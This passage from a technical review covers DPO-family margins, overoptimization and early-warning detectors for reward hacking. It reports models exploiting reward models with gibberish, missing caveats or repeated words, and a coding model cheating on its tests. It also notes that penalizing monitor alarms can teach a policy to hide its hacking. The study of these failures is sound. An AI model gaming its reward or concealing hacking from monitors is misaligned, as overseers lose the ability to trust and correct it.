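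| Start | −50 | −50 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Middle | −52 | −67 | −0.2 and −1.7 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| End | −60 | −90 | −1 and −4 | 3 | 0.05 |

By the end, the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to produce the preferred response than at the start. Since probabilities add up to 1, responses outside the pair must have become more likely, but we can't tell which ones from the margin.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. To see how it could do harm, they trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

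A small example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying a list of numbers for the context by a list for the word, position by position, and adding up the results. Suppose the lists for three words are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context's list in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1). Adding this difference once changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 1.25 as intended, but "Yes" also rises by 1 relative to "No", because the lists for "No" and "Never" are so similar that the difference between them points partly toward "Yes".

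For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two responses in a pair are, based on the model's embeddings of them. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more in training on sets with higher similarity, and it rose in training on the least similar pairs.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as the loss decreased. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, and a reward model picked which one to treat as preferred. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. The experiment shows that margins can grow while the outcome gets worse. Because it compares behavior only before and after training, it doesn't show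 how much optimization would have been safe.

*BPO*, a training method from 2025, tries to prevent displacement by redefining the margin as the smaller of the increase in the preferred response's reward and the decrease in the rejected one's. If we ignore a weighting factor, the margin in the last row of the table would be −1 instead of 3, and training would concentrate on making A more likely again. This change is meant to improve the loss and doesn't measure resistance to overoptimization.

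### When DPO overoptimizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of overoptimization in DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found that a policy trained with DPO can overoptimize even though it never searches for responses that a separate reward model overrates. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, where a smaller β gives the policy a larger KL budget. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

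With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with large KL budgets did best after only a quarter of the training data, then declined as they moved farther from the reference model. The 1B model started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was more resistant. Each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about three points, so the exact position of any one peak is uncertain. However, the same pattern appeared across many runs.

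The researchers fitted the curve d(a − b log d), which Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning with separate reward models. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a/b = 2 the peak is at 7.4 nats, and with a/b = 2.5 it is at 20 nats, so a slightly higher ratio means a much later peak. The curve had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a curve that rises and then falls, but not this formula in particular.

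This study does measure resistance, and its results suggest that margin statistics predict it poorly. For DPO and SLiC, the share of held-out pairs with a positive implicit margin had little or no relationship to win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss, which depends only on the implicit margins, predicted win rate no better.

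Rafailov and colleagues also found that win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after the decline passed a certain point. Some decline is expected because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses resemble its own samples. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's samples is minus a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and can only become negative as the policy changes.

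One explanation for the later decline is that the preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and two judges compare the first two and disagree about which is better. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two equally likely. A policy that gives them 49% each has the same margin and the same loss as one that gives them 1% each, but the second policy produces the third response, which nobody compared, 98% of the time.

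### Aiming for a fixed margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the margin a finite target instead of rewarding endless growth. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to fix a problem with one-sided labels. If A wins every comparison with B, DPO's loss is lowest when the margin is infinite, which gives B zero probability however large β is. A can win every comparison even if only 80% of people prefer it, because the dataset may contain only one label for the pair. A separate reward model usually gives finite scores, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks that protection, although developers can still stop training early.

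IPO's loss for a pair is

(log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss is lowest when the implicit margin is exactly 1/2, so training pulls larger margins back down. Suppose a prompt has two responses that start out equally likely, and judges always prefer the first. DPO pushes the first response's probability toward 100% at any β, while IPO stops at 99.3% when β = 0.1 and at 62% when β = 1. The IPO paper's only tests of this are on toy problems with a few possible actions.

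In the Pythia experiments, IPO's target reduced the decline but did not always prevent it. IPO generally moved the policy less than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. The 6.9B model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO, but smaller models still declined. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes IPO as resolving DPO's overoptimization, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

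With a fixed margin, both probabilities can still fall together, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too. The target is also relative to the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference model makes the rejected response e^8 times as likely as the preferred one and β = 0.1, minimizing the IPO loss perfectly reduces that ratio only to e^3, so the policy is still about 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response.

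### The target margin in SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that this kind of mismatch is common under DPO. In almost half of the training pairs with a positive implicit margin, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. It also subtracts a constant γ from every margin m, so the loss becomes log(1 + e^−(m − γ)). This has the same form as Llama 2's margin term, except that γ is the same for all pairs.

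For example, a preferred response with an average log-probability of −0.8 and a rejected one with −1.0 have a margin of 0.4 when β = 2. Subtracting γ = 1 gives −0.6, so training pushes harder to separate them. The push is still half its maximum when the margin reaches γ and fades gradually after that, so γ does not cap the margin as IPO's target does. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues from SimPO's gradient that this continued pressure drives the model toward extreme confidence, whether or not the answer is factually correct.

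Meng and colleagues cite classical margin theory as motivation for the target margin γ, and their experiments test whether the theory applies to preference optimization. As they raised γ, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, improved at first and then fell, and the preferred responses became less likely. Each win rate measures the final quality of a separately trained model, so the results do not form a curve of quality against KL divergence. They are still direct evidence that a larger target margin can improve accuracy on comparisons while making the policy's own responses worse.

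With tuned settings, SimPO did best on the same benchmark and IPO did worse than DPO. These are win rates adjusted for length:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 44.7% |

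The table reports only final quality, and a method can reach a higher peak without degrading any less under further optimization. SimPO has no KL penalty, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this could in principle lead to reward hacking, though they saw no collapse with proper tuning. Setting γ to zero lowered the result from 21.5% to 16.8% for the first Mistral model, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for the second.

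*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) subtracts a target from each pair's margin, with larger targets for stronger preferences, then divides the result by a learned measure of how uncertain people's feedback on the prompt is. If the margin is 3, the target is 1 and the uncertainty is 2, the loss uses (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A version that also adjusts for length beat DPO in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on the paper's evaluation sets. A reward model judged those comparisons, and they too measure only final quality.

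### Choosing training pairs by margin

Developers can also use margins to decide which pairs to train on. They usually use the external margin, which is the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives the two responses before DPO begins. This margin describes the data, whereas the implicit margin measures how the policy has changed.

Pairs with wide external margins tend to train policies faster. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves a tighter bound on convergence time when training favors pairs with large margins that are consistent with the policy's own probabilities. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested pair selection on image generators, with four images per prompt. Training on the pair with the widest margin improved the generator fastest and gave the best final result, while training on the narrowest pairs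 improved it slowly.

However, the widest margin is not always the best choice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and paired one about two standard deviations above the mean score with one about two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points higher than the usual pairing of the best response with the worst. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 200 are about 5.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 4 for the chosen pairs. Very small margins also did poorly. One possible reason to avoid the extremes is that a reward model's errors are likely to be largest there.

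*Less is More* (2025) guards against such errors by combining external margins with implicit margins from a policy already trained with DPO. A pair gets low priority if any source gives it a small margin. This could filter out pairs that look clear only because one model made a mistake, but not pairs that look clear because the models share a mistake. These selection studies measure training speed or final quality, not how far a policy can move from its reference model before quality falls.

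### Reading a margin curve

Fireworks AI, which offers DPO training as a service, tells users that increasing margins indicate the policy is learning preferences. This is right in a narrow sense. When margins rise on the training pairs, the policy is increasingly favoring the preferred responses over the rejected ones, relative to the reference model. If margins also rise on held-out pairs, the change extends to new comparisons of the same kind.

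The margin curve does not show whether preferred responses have become more likely. A margin of 3 could come from implicit rewards of 2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, or from −1 and −4. These cases can be distinguished by measuring the two rewards separately, as Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes. It also notes that DPO usually works by making rejected responses less likely. In an example log from Thinking Machines, taken about 8% of the way through a run, both rewards are positive, so the policy had made both preferred and rejected responses more likely.

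The units of reported margins can also differ. In that log, the two rewards differ by 0.0215, but the reported margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that. An average margin of 0.0021 would put the loss at 0.692 or higher, but the logged loss is 0.684, so training probably used the larger figure. Margin curves from different tools, or from runs with different values of β, may therefore not be comparable.

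Even a correctly scaled margin describes only responses already in the dataset. To find out whether the policy's own responses are improving, a developer has to sample new responses during training and have someone judge them. In the Pythia runs with large KL budgets, response quality peaked long before the end of the epoch, so a first check at the end would have missed the peak.

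## Could margin statistics give early warning of reward hacking?

Judging new responses throughout a run is expensive, which is why developers use reward models. Margins require almost no extra computation, because the reward model already scores every response. If a margin statistic changed before quality fell, a developer could stop the run in time.

### What a warning has to do

A useful warning comes before gold reward falls and rarely fires on healthy runs. It also works on runs that nobody used to tune it, since a threshold picked after looking at failed runs will always separate those runs from healthy ones. It can't rely on gold reward, because a developer who could measure gold reward would not need a warning.

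A warning signal needs a low false-alarm rate because most runs may be healthy. Suppose 10 of 100 runs develop reward hacking, and a signal catches 80% of them with a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 8 bad runs and 9 healthy ones, so 9 of its 17 alarms are false. Repeated checks add more false alarms. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, about 18% of healthy runs would have at least one.

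The proxy reward alone can't warn of reward hacking because it rises in both good and bad runs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for clinical counseling and another for creative writing, each for 200 steps. Both reward models' scores kept rising, but the counseling policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing policy's fell from 58.9 to 54.8. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that handle images as well as text.

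*EvalStop* (2026) tests checkpoints on outside tasks and stops a run after several declines in a row, so it cannot give a warning before quality starts to fall. This can still be good enough, because the developer keeps the best checkpoint and loses only computing time. In simulations, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. At that rate, about 8 of 9 alarms in the example above would be real. But the simulated failures followed the curves of Gao and colleagues, and real runs may be less regular.

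### The lower tail of held-out margins

One candidate for an early warning is the smallest few percent of margins on held-out pairs, after dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the scores. Small margins are a candidate because margin bounds depend on how many pairs fall below a threshold, and because the benchmark scores that best tracked overoptimization in Kim and colleagues' experiments depended on the smallest margin in each group.

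The tail of the margin distribution can reveal errors that are hard to see in the average. The hypothetical reward model discussed earlier scores most responses exactly right but adds 10 points to one in 1,000. A test set of 5,000 pairs would contain about ten overrated responses, and about five would be the rejected response in their pair. Those five pairs would have normalized margins near −8.5. With perfect labels, nearly every other margin would be positive.

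Real labels are noisier. If 16% of labels go against the majority view, a reward model that always sided with the majority would have 800 negative margins out of 5,000, so a developer would have to read the pairs with the most extreme margins instead of counting the negative ones. The test set would probably miss rarer errors. If the reward model overrated one response in 100,000, there would be a 90% chance that the test set contained no such response.

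The bigger problem is that a margin statistic computed on held-out pairs stays the same throughout training, because neither the reward model nor the pairs change as the policy trains. The statistic might help a developer choose a reward model, but it cannot give early warning of reward hacking during a run. Adding pairs from the current policy would require new labels, which amounts to measuring gold reward.

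### Pairs that contain a known exploit

A developer who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly by pairing good responses with versions that contain the flaw. The signed margin is the good response's score minus the flawed one's. A negative margin means that optimization would favor the flaw, and its size indicates how strongly.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs in 13 categories. For 784 of them, two attorneys prepared questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. The table shows how often eight public reward models preferred the good response on 967 test pairs.

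| Reward model | All pairs | Weakest category | Type of flaw in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | False or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answer to a different question |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Missing caveats |
| Skywork V2 Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | False or unsupported authority |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Style over substance |
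| Skywork Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | False or unsupported authority |
| FsfairX, 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Missing caveats |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |

Five of the eight reward models did worse than chance in at least one category, which the averages did not show. Larger models were not consistently safer. These percentages use only the sign of each margin, so they do not show how strongly a reward model would push a policy toward each flaw.

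A weakness in a reward model also does no harm unless the policy learns to exploit it. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the answer without caveats higher in nearly four pairs out of five, yet it produced the largest gold gain of the four public reward models in the Pythia-2.8B runs described earlier. Those runs were short and used general prompts, and their gold model may not have penalized missing caveats.

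HARVE is the paper's method for repairing such weaknesses without retraining. It averages the differences between the two responses' embeddings over the pairs where the reward model scored the flawed response higher. It then reduces the final layer's weight on that average direction. For example, suppose the final layer's weights are (3, 1), and a flawed response's embedding differs from the good one's by (−0.2, 1). The signed margin is −0.4, in favor of the flawed response. Setting the second weight to zero changes the margin to +0.6.

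The edit raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points on average in the categories used to design it. In the remaining categories, five reward models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues did not optimize a policy against any of the reward models, before or after editing, so their results can't show whether low scores on these pairs predict reward hacking or whether the edit delays it.

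Pairs like these also cover only the flaws that someone thought of, and few developers would have written pairs for two that appeared in the runs by Baldo and colleagues. About 60% of the counseling policy's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story by the writing policy contained the word "galactic".

Their own method, Dynalize, looks for new exploits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks later responses for that habit and subtracts a penalty. Policies trained this way had final scores of 3.80 and 60.5 on the two benchmarks, higher than the best checkpoints of the ordinary runs. Dynalize is closer to continuous inspection than to a margin statistic, and it relies on a language model to judge which habits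 are bad. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent hacking, presumably because the policy could find others.

### Margins beyond the familiar range

The current policy's reward margin over a reference response, such as one from the initial policy, changes during training. The reward model learned from pairs whose margins fell within a certain range, so it is extrapolating once the policy's margins leave that range.

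The earlier best-of-n examples show how a margin alarm could work or mislead. An alarm could be set at the gap that only 5% of random pairs of ordinary responses exceed, which is about 2.8 points when scores have a standard deviation of 1. With the reward model that badly overrates one response in 1,000, the average margin exceeds this threshold near n = 60, before gold reward peaks near n = 140. With the reward models that have only normally distributed noise, the average margin exceeds the equivalent threshold near n = 220, but this is a false alarm because their gold reward never falls.

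Counting extreme margins would separate these cases better than averaging them. At n = 10, about 1% of the selected responses would already score roughly 10 points above an ordinary response, which would almost never happen with normally distributed noise. But this works only because the error is so large. If the flaw added 2 points instead of 10, most overrated responses would score no higher than good ones.

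Fu and colleagues saw quality fall once the average margin over the initial policy's responses passed about 1.4. That margin is ordinary for a training pair, so an alarm triggered by margins outside the training range would probably have come too late.

Some text does score far above the normal range. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models score highly. The table shows average scores from two searches on each of two reward models. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

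| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.8 | 14.8 |
| Random text | −3.4 | −7.9 |

On the Llama-based model, 97.6% of the gibberish from the first search and all of it from the second scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random text scored badly, so unfamiliar input alone does not produce high scores. High-scoring gibberish is rare, but optimization can find it. The earlier search by Kwa and colleagues on two older reward models found nothing comparable.

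An alarm based on extreme margins would catch most of the gibberish in the Llama column, where the average margins over GPT-5 are 16 and 26 points. It might miss some in the Qwen column, where one piece of gibberish scored 15.6 against 14.4 for GPT-5's answer, a margin that would look normal between two sensible responses. A fixed limit on the score itself would work even worse, because scores vary by prompt. GPT-5's answer to one prompt scored 30.6 on the Llama-based model, almost as high as the average gibberish from the first search.

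These searches had no KL penalty and were designed to move away from ordinary language. They show that such text exists, but a policy that starts from fluent answers may never produce it.

### Disagreement and unfamiliarity

Another possible warning is the spread of margins that reward models trained with different seeds give the same response. Margins are better than scores here because each model can add its own constant to every score, and that constant cancels in the margin. Suppose five models with comparable scales all give a response a margin of 3 over the reference, but give another response margins of 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 3 for both, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first response and 2.6 for the second, whose high average depends on a single model.

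In the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues, the variance among five reward models grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their average score. That figure covers the whole run, so we can't tell from it whether the variance rose before gold reward fell. The variance also doesn't reflect errors that all the models share, and measuring it multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

Another approach uses one reward model and takes less compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so its error can be used to measure how unusual a response is. Best-of-n then subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's score and picks the response with the highest result. For example, with a multiplier of 0.5, a response with a score of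 2.5 and an error of 3 ends up at 1.0 and loses to a response with a score of 2 and an error of 0.5, which ends up at 1.75.

The researchers tested this on problems with known answers, sampling up to 512 responses per problem. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n / n = 512 | MATH-500, best n / n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n / n = 512 |
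|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Score minus unfamiliarity | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Lowest unfamiliarity only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Penalizing unfamiliar responses removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the combined rule still lost 7.5 points. Ignoring the reward model altogether worked best on both of the harder sets, which suggests its scores were a poor guide there.

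These results support the idea that hacked responses tend to be unfamiliar to the reward model. A rise in the average unfamiliarity of the selected responses as n grows could therefore serve as a warning, but Yu and colleagues tested the measure only as a way to choose responses. Unusual responses can also be very good, so real improvement would sometimes trigger the warning.

### Signals in the hidden states

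A margin reduces everything the reward model has computed about two responses to one number. Several detectors instead use hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers and discards information that does not help predict preferences. GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked based on signs such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point. In a plot of these lists, most of the responses labeled as hacked lay far from the initial policy's responses.

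The warning statistic groups the current policy's responses into clusters. It multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's center to the nearest response from the initial policy, and adds up the results. For example, a cluster of 90 responses at a distance of 1 and a cluster of 10 at a distance of 20 give a total of 290. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the statistic jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The proposed stopping rule ends training when the statistic changes between checks by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. If the earlier changes averaged 5, a change of 60 would stop the run.

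*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), replaces the clusters with a statistical test. The test measures how far each response is from the initial policy's average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose each list has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the average by 1 and 0.5 is one standard deviation away on the first number and five on the second, so its squared distance is 1² + 5² = 26. Only 1% of ordinary responses exceed 9.2. The warning statistic is the share of responses that exceed a limit like this.

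Across four language models, this share was low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy optimized an ordinary reward model. The paper emphasizes that the rise coincided with the appearance of outliers, which is true almost by definition because the statistic counts outliers. Better evidence that the rise reflects hacking is that GPT-4 separately labeled many of the outliers as hacked. In the hidden states of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking, so a developer who optimizes one would have to train a second reward model of this special type to monitor the run.

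*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains its detector before the main run. One policy searches for ways to exploit the reward model, while a second network learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's hidden states. During the main run, the second network reduces the reward for suspicious responses.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses with similar hidden states in the policy tend to get similar scores from the reward model. They also observed that on-policy margins often shrink late in training, as a policy's responses become more alike. Narrowing on-policy margins are therefore a poor warning sign of reward hacking, since they can mean only that the policy has settled on one kind of answer.

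Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, ran the strictest test of a detector on a model it had not seen. They studied a coding model that cheated on its tests only after reinforcement learning. A different language model wrote examples of cheating and honest solutions, and the researchers trained a monitor on the coding model's hidden states, before reinforcement learning, as it read these examples. They then applied the monitor, without further training, to 553 responses from the model after reinforcement learning.

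The monitor flagged every response that cheated, plus 14 that the answer-checking rules had counted as honest. Ten of those 14 contained passages about cheating, so some of these flags may have been justified. Even so, 14 out of at most 553 honest responses is a false-alarm rate of at least 2.5%. At that rate, if only 1% of a policy's responses cheated, most flags would be false alarms. A developer would have to watch for a rise in the overall rate of flags instead of trusting each one.

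### Which signals come early enough?

The clearest evidence that hacking can be predicted in advance comes from a study of coding models, though it does not use margins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking before a run begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack the tests. Their simulator gives each training problem a probability of a correct response, a hacked one or something else. It learns from completed runs how each batch of responses changes those probabilities, then simulates new runs, which takes much less compute than training them.

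The researchers fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in eight training setups of a 4-billion-parameter model. They ran each setup ten times to check. The typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a setup to predict the other five was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. A model's hacking rate before training was not enough to predict the onset, because the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem also affected it.

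The other signals have much weaker evidence about timing:

| Signal | Evidence about timing |
|---|---|
| Outside benchmarks, *EvalStop* | Fires after quality starts to fall, by design |
| Margins on flawed pairs, Liu and colleagues | None, since the study optimized no policy |
| Unfamiliarity, Yu and colleagues | None, since the study compared ways of choosing responses |
| Cluster distances, Miao and colleagues (2024) | Jumps during training, but with some delay, as the paper acknowledges |
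| Share of outliers, Miao and colleagues (2025) | Rises during training as outliers appear; the main results give no lead over the fall in quality |
| Policy's hidden states, Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Change before the first cheating words within a response; no test of lead time across training |

A margin statistic would need a test like the one in *SimHack*, with repeated runs, setups not used to tune the statistic, and a measured gap between the alarm and the fall in gold reward. Adding a successful alarm to the reward is risky because, as Deng and colleagues point out, it can teach a policy to hide its hacking from the monitor.

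### Rewards without margins

Margin statistics apply only where a learned reward model supplies the score. Baldo and colleagues describe automatic checks, such as unit tests for code and known answers in mathematics, as the standard reward for language models today. These checks give a fixed reward for passing and nothing for failing, so there is no learned margin to monitor.

The reward variance can still be calculated, but it can't be used to detect hacking. If a share p of responses pass and each pass earns 1 point, the variance is p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 90% it is 0.09, whether the policy solved the problems or tampered with the tests. A monitor for these runs has to examine the responses or the hidden states. A margin-based warning could help in open-ended work such as counseling and creative writing, where learned reward models remain useful because no program can check the answer.
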